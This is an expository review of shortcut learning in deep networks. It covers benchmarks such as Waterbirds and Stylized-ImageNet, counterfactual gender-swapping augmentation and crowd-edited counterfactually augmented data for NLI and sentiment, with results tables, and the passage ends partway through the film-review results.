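# Counterfactual, contrastive and grouped training data as a remedy for shortcut learning in deep networks

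## Shortcuts, and why more data of the same kind does not remove them

A deep neural network learns to classify from examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as the name of the animal in it, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels. The usual procedure minimises the average loss, where the loss is a number that grows as the output departs from the label. For *n* examples $(x_i, y_i)$, parameters $\theta$ and a loss $\ell$, it looks for the $\theta$ that makes

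$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

as small as possible. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM); ordinary training is a plainer one.

This objective constrains only the outputs. A network can lower its average loss using any property of the input that correlates with the label, including ones its designers never considered. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

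The signs of disease in the lungs are a core feature, a property of the input that determines the label under the intended task. The token is a spurious feature, a property whose correlation with the label can change outside the training data. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on data like the training data and fails when conditions change. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) describes two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds spend more time on water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when one photographer signed all the waterbird pictures.

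The standard test of a trained network does not expose a shortcut, because the test data contain the same correlations as the training data. Researchers split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other, which is called an i.i.d. test (for "independent and identically distributed"). *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) gives a plausible medical example. Patients with a severe effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, are less mobile, so staff more often image them lying down. A diagnostic model could use the camera view instead of the fluid and still be accurate on any test set with the same pattern. Detecting the shortcut requires either an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data, or a direct intervention on the suspect variable.

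### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a small example of the problem. Their training set has 4,000 images, half with a star and half with a moon. The stars are always in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three do equally well on an i.i.d. test.

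For the OOD test, the researchers placed stars and moons anywhere on the canvas. A fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights, had reached 100% accuracy in training but scored 51.0% on this test, about chance. It had learned the location rule, which is easy for such a network because a weighted sum that adds the pixels in the two star quarters and subtracts those in the two moon quarters solves the training task. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position and in this experiment averaged the results over the whole image, scored 100% on both sets.

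An OOD test is evidence only about the correlation it breaks. The test of the convolutional network moved the objects but left their sizes unchanged, so the network could have passed by counting pixels instead of learning shape. Geirhos and colleagues point out that ruling this out would take another test with randomised sizes.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies the same design to robot policies that receive a spoken or written task along with camera images. During training, each task always came with its own irrelevant visual cue. The test swaps the cues, so task A appears with cue B and task B with cue A. Besides the success rate, the paper reports a shortcut rate, the percentage of swapped trials in which the robot attempts the task that belongs to the cue. This addition is useful because a low success rate alone could mean only that the robot fails when the scene is unfamiliar.

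### Waterbirds in numbers

Waterbirds is the most common benchmark in this literature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background; the remaining 5% of each have the opposite one. A group is all the examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature, here the background, so Waterbirds has four groups. *ExMap* (2024), which uses the same benchmark, lists the training size of each group, and these add up to the 4,795 images that Sagawa and colleagues report.

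| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

A rule that labels an image "waterbird" if it contains water and "landbird" otherwise, regardless of the bird, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, an average accuracy of 95.0%. It is wrong on all of the other 240, so its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero.

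Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure. A plain average over that set would give the background rule an accuracy of 50%. They instead weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, which brings the rule's accuracy back to 95%. Published "average accuracy" on Waterbirds can therefore be high even for a model that fails whenever the background doesn't match the bird.

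Real networks scored between the background rule and the intended one. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, with ordinary training. After one pass through the data, its accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to what the background rule would score. After 300 passes, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. By then it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it had fitted those few images without learning a rule that worked on new images of the same kind. Steinmann and colleagues give memorisation of the exceptions as one reason why very large models are prone to shortcuts.

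These are old results on an old model, but the benchmark is still in use. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses it and also tests a recent vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-Thinking, with an explicit instruction to ignore the background.

### Why some cues win

The background covers most of the picture, while the bird often covers little of it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found that this difference matters in addition to how well each feature predicts the label. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A feature with predictivity 0.9 gives the right label on its own for 90% of examples.

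Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data so that they could vary availability and predictivity independently. Each example starts as two hidden numbers, one core and one shortcut. Each number is scaled by an amplification factor and placed along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and the network receives only the sum of the two resulting vectors. Raising the shortcut's amplification makes it more available without changing its predictivity. Because both numbers carry some information about the label, even a statistically optimal classifier may use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it.

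When the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, deep networks could come to rely on a less predictive shortcut if it was available enough, such as one with a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification. This bias grew with network depth. Linear models showed hardly any of it, but a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinearity (ReLU or Tanh) was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues also derive the effect mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their amplification. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, where *a* is the amplification and $\mu$ is a quantity that rises with predictivity. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to $\mu \approx 1.28$ and one of 0.85 to $\mu \approx 1.04$, so the network should be more sensitive to the worse predictor once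 that feature has about 1.24 times the amplification of the other. I would not rely on that number, because the derivation approximates the network's behaviour in several places and gives the direction of the bias much more clearly than its size.

Experiments with images gave similar results. A ResNet-18 trained on pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours both indicated the label, was biased towards the larger shape even when that shape's colour predicted the label less well. Using images sampled from Waterbirds, the team held the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of that accuracy.

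Availability only partly explains why networks learn shortcuts. Steinmann and colleagues cite work in which networks learned a shortcut that was no easier to learn than the core feature, and other work in which the core feature was noisier than the shortcut. The distinction has nonetheless spread, and *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) applies it to a robot that picks up objects, where a background texture can be easier to learn than the object's shape and pose.

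### What labelled examples leave open

Suppose that every input contains a core feature *u* and a spurious feature *v*, and that each of them fully determines the label in the training distribution. Then some rule $f(u)$ and some rule $g(v)$ both label every example from that distribution correctly, so their losses are identical on any sample, however large. More data from the same distribution therefore cannot favor one rule over the other.

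Removing the 240 exceptions from Waterbirds, for example, leaves 4,555 images in which every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water. The same images and labels could be used to train a habitat classifier, for which the bird is an irrelevant detail, and every label would still be correct. The data therefore cannot determine whether a network should learn to classify birds or habitats. Steinmann and colleagues make the related point that a feature is spurious only relative to a task.

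Proposals to change the form of training data rest on this non-identifiability argument. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel, 2020) states it in causal terms: more examples from one biased distribution cannot reveal the mechanism that produces the labels, so learning it requires either strong assumptions or a different type of training information.

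Real correlations are rarely perfect, and when there are exceptions, the shortcut and the intended rule no longer fit the data equally well. More data or longer training could then favour the intended rule. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) tested this on simulated data by varying the strength of the correlation and the length of training. Longer training moved the model towards the causal solution when the correlation was 0.95 or below, but further into the shortcut when it was exactly 1. The argument that more data of the same kind cannot remove a shortcut therefore holds strictly only for a perfect correlation, and below that the problem is one of degree.

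It is less clear how reassuring this is. In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of images, and 300 passes over the data raised worst-group accuracy from 6.7% to 60.0%, but no higher. Ten times as many images collected in the same proportions would contain 560 waterbirds on land instead of 56, which may well help a network generalise. But predicting the bird from the background would still be 95.0% accurate, and waterbirds on land would still have 1.2% of the weight in the average loss.

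A larger dataset is not necessarily more varied, and Geirhos and colleagues observed in 2020 that even large and varied datasets usually keep many shortcut opportunities. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) explains how shortcuts arise in datasets pooled from many sources when relevant and irrelevant factors are statistically dependent in training. It proves that low diversity within each sub-dataset and large differences between sub-datasets both lead to this dependence. For example, if every laboratory films its own tasks in front of its own wall, a model can use the wall to identify the task, and recordings from another laboratory only add another such wall.

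Assumptions built into a model can rule out shortcuts that the labels do not. The convolutional network avoided the location shortcut because its architecture builds in the assumption that position does not matter. But this architecture does not prevent a network from relying on backgrounds. ResNet-50 is also convolutional, and it relied on them in Waterbirds.

The alternative is to use edited examples or information about how examples are grouped. A label-flipping edit makes a small change to a core feature so that a different label becomes correct, such as changing a few words to make a favourable film review unfavourable. A label-preserving edit changes a spurious feature and keeps the label, such as replacing the lake behind a waterbird with a forest. Groupings record which examples belong together. They can be groups in the Waterbirds sense or environments, which are subsets collected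 under different conditions and with different spurious correlations.

The distinction between assumptions and data is not sharp. Teney and colleagues count hand-designed data augmentation as an assumption because its designer decides beforehand which changes should not affect the label. Many label-preserving edits are augmentations of this kind. Moving the waterbird to the forest, for example, helps only if someone already suspects that the background is a shortcut. An annotator who edits an example to change its label doesn't need to identify the shortcut, but must know what would make the other label correct.

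## Randomising the suspected shortcut, 2018 to 2020

The most direct way to stop a network from relying on a suspected spurious feature is to edit the training examples so that the feature varies at random while the labels stay the same. The feature then no longer predicts the label. In Waterbirds, for example, every training image could be given a copy with the same bird and label but the opposite kind of background.

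| Background | Landbirds | Waterbirds | Share of waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, original images | 3,498 | 56 | 1.6% |
| Water, original images | 184 | 1,057 | 85.2% |
| Land, after adding copies | 3,682 | 1,113 | 23.2% |
| Water, after adding copies | 3,682 | 1,113 | 23.2% |

The same thing happens whatever the starting counts. If $n(y,v)$ is the number of images with label *y* and background *v*, and $v'$ is the opposite background, the new count is $n(y,v)+n(y,v')$ for both backgrounds. The best background-only rule now predicts "landbird" for every image and is right on 76.8% of them, no better than a rule that ignores the picture. Swapping each background with probability one half, instead of adding a copy, gives the same expected proportions without doubling the dataset.

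Shortcuts that nobody has identified remain, because the copies keep everything the edit does not change. A photographer's signature on all the waterbird pictures would also appear on every copy and would identify waterbirds as reliably as before. The edit must also leave the core feature intact. For example, a background swap that cuts off the bird's feet removes evidence the network should use.

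### Swapping gendered words

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to text under the name "counterfactual data augmentation". Its edits leave the label unchanged, unlike those in the confusingly named "counterfactually augmented data", which flip it.

One of their tasks was coreference resolution, grouping the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. In "The doctor ran because he is late", a system should link "he" to the doctor, and the link should be equally strong if the pronoun is "she". Lu and colleagues measured bias for each occupation as the difference between the scores for the two pronouns, averaged over sentence templates. They then averaged the size of that difference over all occupations.

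Their remedy turns a dataset *D* of inputs *x* and labels *y* into

$$D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x, y) \in D\},$$

where the function *c* replaces each gendered word with its partner from a list, such as "actor" with "actress". In one neural coreference system, this reduced the bias from 3.00 to 1.03, or by 66%. The system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 67.40 on unedited test data, compared with 67.20 before. An older method, which removes the gender component from the numerical representations of gender-neutral words, reduced the bias by 32%, and the two methods together reduced it by 83%. The bias test is favourable to swapping, however, because its sentence pairs differ by the same kind of swap that the training data contained.

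Names were an early difficulty. Swapping every gendered word would turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth", so Lu and colleagues left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a proper noun. This exemption also preserves the correlations between names, pronouns and occupations, but swapping without it produces errors. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports that 22 of 500 sentences checked from a dictionary-based swap (4.4%) were wrong, mostly because a pronoun no longer matched a name.

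*It's All in the Name* (2019) proposed swapping names as well. According to *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023), the method uses US Social Security data to pair first names by how common and how gender-specific they are. Some swaps would not make sense even with a perfect list of pairs, because gender is relevant to the meaning. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a woman who has hot flashes because of menopause.

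Grammatical gender is a harder problem. To make the German engineer in "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" a woman, an editor has to change four words: "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, automated this in four steps. Their program parses the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, infers which other words must change to agree with it, and generates the new word forms. The third step uses a probability model of the words' grammatical tags $m_i$:

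$$P(m_1,\dots,m_n) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\prod_{i}\phi_i(m_i)\,\prod_{i\to j}\psi_{ij}(m_i, m_j)$$

The second product runs over the pairs in which word *i* depends grammatically on word *j*, as an adjective depends on its noun. The factor $\psi_{ij}$ is large when the two words agree as their parts of speech and grammatical relation require. The factor $\phi_i$ is larger when word *i* keeps its original tag, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one.

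For Spanish, the simpler of two versions had 93% precision and 74% recall, so it missed about a quarter of the tags it should have changed. It handled conjunctions such as "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer) poorly, because the model cannot represent that both nouns refer to one person. Even so, Zmigrod and colleagues report that the edited text reduced gender stereotyping in language models by a factor of 2.5 on average across four languages. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) later reused their model for translation data in Spanish, French and Italian.

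### Stylized-ImageNet

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) suspected that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, recognise objects by texture more than by shape. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and outline drawings, but this was weak evidence of this bias because networks tend to fail on unfamiliar kinds of image in general.

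The researchers therefore built a cue-conflict test, in which an image's shape and texture indicate different categories. They used style transfer, which renders the content of one image in the style of another, to produce images such as a cat with elephant skin. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 textures from 16 categories into 1,280 test images. All four networks in the study had classified all the original photographs and textures correctly. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50.

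This score ignores the many answers that match neither cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) ran their own ResNet-50 on the same kind of images. It chose the shape category for 11.7% of them, the texture category for 48.4%, and something else for the remaining images, about 40%.

To make texture uninformative in training, Geirhos and colleagues gave each ImageNet image the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. Their style-transfer method, AdaIN, works on a network's feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where in the image a pattern occurs. If a feature map $X_i$ of the photograph has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the edited map is

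$$\hat{X}_i = \hat{\sigma}_i\,\frac{X_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} + \hat{\mu}_i,$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ and $\hat{\sigma}_i$ come from the painting. A second network converts the edited maps back into an image. The arrangement of the patterns largely survives, and with it the object's outline, while their overall statistics now match the painting.

Geirhos and colleagues checked the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, with a network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its top five answers included the right category for 70.0% of images when it was trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but for only 10.0% when it was trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. The top-five accuracy of an unrestricted ResNet-50 fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%. The edit had evidently removed most of the useful local information while leaving the objects recognisable.

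Training on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The effects on accuracy and robustness depended on how the researchers combined the stylised images with ordinary ones. The corruption error in the table below is an average over 15 types of damage to the test images, such as noise, blur and fog.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption error (lower is better) |
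|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The paper's title claims that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", which is more than these numbers support. The network with the 81% shape bias saw only stylised images in this training. It lost 16 points of ImageNet accuracy, and its error on the 15-corruption benchmark was slightly higher than the ordinary network's. It did better under noise but much worse under changes in brightness. On a different set of distortions, which included low contrast and several kinds of noise, it beat the ordinary network in almost every case. Error on the 15-corruption benchmark improved only when the training set contained both stylised and ordinary images.

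### Shape or variety

Stylisation makes texture uninformative, but it also makes the training images much more varied. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these two effects using edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines with no texture. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet categories. Each network except the baseline trained first on one kind of altered image, then on those images and ordinary photographs together.

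| Altered images in training | Cue-conflict answers by shape (of 100) | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |

Training with edge maps increased shape-based answers more than training with stylised photographs did, but it gave lower accuracy on corrupted images than training with no altered images. Adding style raised that accuracy by about 13 points for photographs and 10 for edge maps. The most robust network, with 79.0% accuracy on corrupted images, was trained on photographs blended with stylised edge maps and gave only 22 shape-based answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produced the robustness and that shape bias was a by-product.

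One weakness of the edge-map result is that the network may have made poor use of the edge maps, because they look very unlike photographs and had only a hundredth of the weight of ordinary images in the second stage of training. But this does not explain why the blended images gave the best robustness with a fairly low shape bias. A test on 200 categories also agreed with the main result. Training on edge maps before stylised images increased shape bias but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 52.4% to 47.7%.

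Hermann and colleagues had already shown that shape bias could be increased without paintings. They trained ResNet-50 for longer, with random colour changes, blur, noise and less severe cropping, and its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet categories, rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but its ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

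The results of the intermediate steps are consistent with the conclusion of Mummadi and colleagues. Colour changes alone brought accuracy on sketches to 28.1%, with a shape bias of only 25.8%. The last two steps, stronger augmentation and longer training, raised the shape bias from 48.7% to 62.2% but did not further improve accuracy on sketches.

The same study found that random cropping, a standard augmentation, was partly responsible for the texture bias. Random cropping preserves the label while varying an object's position and size, which makes these spurious features less informative. But a crop could cover as little as 8% of the image and cut off most of the object's outline, a core feature. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its ImageNet accuracy fell to 70.7%.

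### Was it texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that its style transfer copies colours and fragments of outline along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture cue takes up more of the image than the shape cue. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

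*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides separate evidence that the background matters. It reports that removing texture from the background of the test images raised the shape-bias scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did. Changing the test images can therefore raise the score without changing the network.

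Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the overall shape. It kept only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as parts and contours. People kept 98%, 97% and 76% in the same three tests. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62% in the 6 × 6 test. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the ordinary ResNet-50 relied mainly on local shape.

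The 28% is strong evidence against a pure texture rule, since shuffled pieces keep their texture. But shuffling also creates artificial edges, and the smoothing filter leaves some texture behind, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Their test and the cue-conflict test also measure different things. If texture and shape each suffice to identify an object, a network may lose little accuracy when texture is missing and still classify by texture when the two disagree. The new results therefore do not contradict the 22% shape bias from 2018, but they cast doubt on whether "texture" is the right name for the cue the network used.

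The best-supported claim in the 2018 work is that changing the training images, with the architecture held fixed, is enough to change which cues ResNet-50 follows. Training on a mixture of stylised and ordinary images also made the network more robust to corruption. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended much more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs. The claim that shape bias causes robustness is less well supported, and a high shape-bias score does not replace testing a network under the conditions it will face.

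## Editing examples until the label changes, 2019 to 2020

Label-flipping edits don't require anyone to name the spurious feature first, unlike the swaps and stylised images above. For *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowd workers to make such edits to texts, then trained classifiers on the originals and edited versions together. This mixture is now called counterfactually augmented data (CAD).

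The method relies on a causal definition of "spurious", because the statistics of a training set don't show which correlations are spurious and which are genuine. Kaushik and colleagues call an association spurious if it comes from confounding, such as a common cause, rather than from a causal path between the feature and the label. One way to apply the definition is to ask whether changing only the feature would change the label. Changing a film's genre from horror to romance does not make an unfavourable review favourable, whereas replacing "awful" with "excellent" can. Genre is therefore spurious for this task, however well it predicts the label.

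A correlation can vary between settings without being spurious in this sense. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the word "boring", which may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance but is directly relevant to the reviewer's opinion of either.

### Sentence pairs and their give-away words

One task in the study was to classify film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative. The other was natural language inference (NLI), deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if the premise does neither.

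The sentence pairs came from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built it with about 2,500 crowd workers and described it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. The workers saw captions of photographs, but not the photographs themselves, and wrote three new captions for each: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

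Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used nearly the same procedure for MultiNLI, whose 433,000 pairs cover ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. The training set and the "matched" test set use the same five genres. The "mismatched" test set uses the other five, which makes it an OOD test. The change of genre barely affected a strong model of the time, which scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched one. The same model scored 60.7% on SNLI, compared with 86.7% when it was trained on SNLI itself.

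Both corpora contain a shortcut that comes from the way people wrote the hypotheses. Without it, a classifier that never sees the premise should do little better than always guessing the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on only the hypotheses from ten NLI datasets, and it beat the most-common-label baseline on six. On SNLI it scored 69.0%, twice the baseline of 34.3%.

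*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traced this to the workers' habits. Many workers wrote contradictions by adding "no" or "nobody", or by saying that someone was asleep, which contradicts most activities. "Cat" indicated contradiction, probably because many captions described dogs. "Animal" and "outdoors" indicated entailment, and both ideas appear in the example from the instructions. Full NLI models had learned these cues too. The best of three scored 93.4% on the SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the ones it got wrong.

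Deleting the easy pairs would not solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word only in entailments and neutral pairs, and it would become a shortcut to those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing such cues across the labels instead, and label-flipping edits are one way to do that.

The problem has persisted beyond the models of 2018. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same kind of cue in NLI data written by language models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest cues to contradiction in SNLI.

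### Collecting the edits

Kaushik and colleagues told their editors to make the new label apply, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. In one review, an editor changed "worst" to "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Others made praise sarcastic by putting it in quotation marks, or wrote that something was "supposed to be" fantastic.

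The researchers left out the longest 20% of reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers edited each review. After rejecting about 2% of the edits, the researchers had at least one usable edit for 2,440 reviews and kept one per review. They paired each original review with its edit and used 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

For SNLI, workers edited either the hypothesis or the premise and left the other sentence unchanged. They did this once for each of the two labels the original pair did not have.

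| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Students are inside of a lecture hall. | Students are indoors. | Entailment |
| Edited hypothesis | (unchanged) | Students are on the soccer field. | Contradiction |
| Original | A woman is cutting something with scissors. | A woman uses a tool. | Entailment |
| Edited premise | A woman is reading something about scissors. | (unchanged) | Contradiction |

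Three other workers checked the label of every edited pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The final training set has 1,666 original pairs and 6,664 edited pairs, four for each original.

Editing was slower than ordinary labelling. In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to edit a review and four to edit a sentence. Workers earned $0.65 per edit and $0.15 per check, and the whole study cost $10,778.14.

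The same review can be minimally edited in more than one way. When Kaushik and colleagues compared two editors' changes to the same review, the positions that both had changed made up, on average, 25.5% of the positions that either had changed. This overlap fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. Each edit therefore identifies one set of words that can reverse the opinion, and a long review may contain several such sets.

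### Why "horror" loses its weight

The counts work out much as they did for the swapped backgrounds in Waterbirds, except that the edit reverses the label and leaves the spurious feature alone. If $n(y,v)$ original reviews have label *y* and a feature *v*, such as the word "horror", and $y'$ is the opposite label, the new count is

$$n(y,v) + n(y',v)$$

for both labels. If 40 horror reviews were negative and 10 positive, for example, the combined data contain 50 of each, and "horror" on its own no longer predicts anything. The same arithmetic holds for every word and combination of words that the editors don't touch, including shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

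The arithmetic also applies to core features that the editors happen to leave unchanged, a weakness that *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses. The arithmetic does not protect against the editors' own habits either. Feder and colleagues warn that people who avoid one shortcut when rewriting a sentence may introduce another.

Kaushik and colleagues observed the effect directly in linear classifiers, which give each word a weight. In classifiers trained on the original reviews, "horror" and "script" were among the strongest signs of a negative review, and "romantic" and "especially" among the strongest signs of a positive one. In classifiers trained on originals and edits together, these words had little weight. The paper's explanation, that people never edited such words, is slightly too strong, because "even", one of the supposedly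 irrelevant words, is also among those that editors most often removed from negative reviews.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, asked why a classifier would use the spurious feature at all when the core feature is available. In their simplest model, a hidden common cause *z* influences a core feature $x_1$ and a spurious feature $x_2$, but only $x_1$ influences the label:

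$$x_1 = bz + u_1,\qquad x_2 = cz + u_2,\qquad y = ax_1 + u_y.$$

The *u* terms are independent noise. With enough data, linear regression gives $x_1$ the weight *a* and $x_2$ the weight zero, so there is no shortcut. This changes if the regression sees only a noisy measurement of $x_1$. With $\sigma_z^2$, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ for the variances of *z*, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ for that of the measurement error, the weight of $x_2$ becomes

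$$\beta_2 = \frac{abc\,\sigma_z^2\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\sigma_z^2(b^2\sigma_2^2 + c^2\sigma_1^2) + \sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2(c^2\sigma_z^2 + \sigma_2^2)}.$$

This is zero without measurement error and grows in size as the error grows, because $x_2$ carries information about *z* and so about the part of $x_1$ that the noise obscures. The researchers argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text has a similar effect. If an editor sets $x_1$ independently of *z*, $x_2$ no longer helps predict the label, even if $x_1$ is still noisy.

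In the reverse version of the model, the reviewer's opinion is a cause of the text, and the editor writes what the reviewer would have written if they had held the opposite opinion. Both versions imply that noise in the core features should make a classifier rely more on the spurious ones, and that noise elsewhere should do the reverse. To test this, the researchers substituted random words for the passages that people had identified as relevant to the label. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell by about 11% on IMDb and 29% on reviews from Yelp, a site for rating local businesses. Noise in the rest of the text lowered accuracy on IMDb by about 10% but raised it on Yelp by 1.5%. These results went in the predicted direction, but the researchers describe the analysis as speculative, and real text does not divide neatly into an $x_1$ and an $x_2$.

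### Accuracy on film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues added the edited reviews to the training set as ordinary examples. The loss did not use the pairing between each edit and its original, unlike the gradient supervision that Teney and colleagues proposed in 2020. The table shows two of the study's five kinds of model: a Bi-LSTM, a small recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, and BERT, a larger network already trained on a large amount of other text.

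| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original test | Bi-LSTM, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7k original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1.7k edited | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3.4k, half original and half edited | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3.4k original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19k original | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
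| 19k original and 1.7k edited | 88.7% | 79.5% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The Bi-LSTM trained on 1,700 originals did little better than chance on edited reviews. BERT's accuracy fell much less, perhaps because the correlations in these reviews did not hold in its pretraining text. In the fairest comparison, between the two training sets of 3,400 reviews, replacing half the originals with edits lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.7 points on original reviews and raised it by 9.0 points on edited ones.

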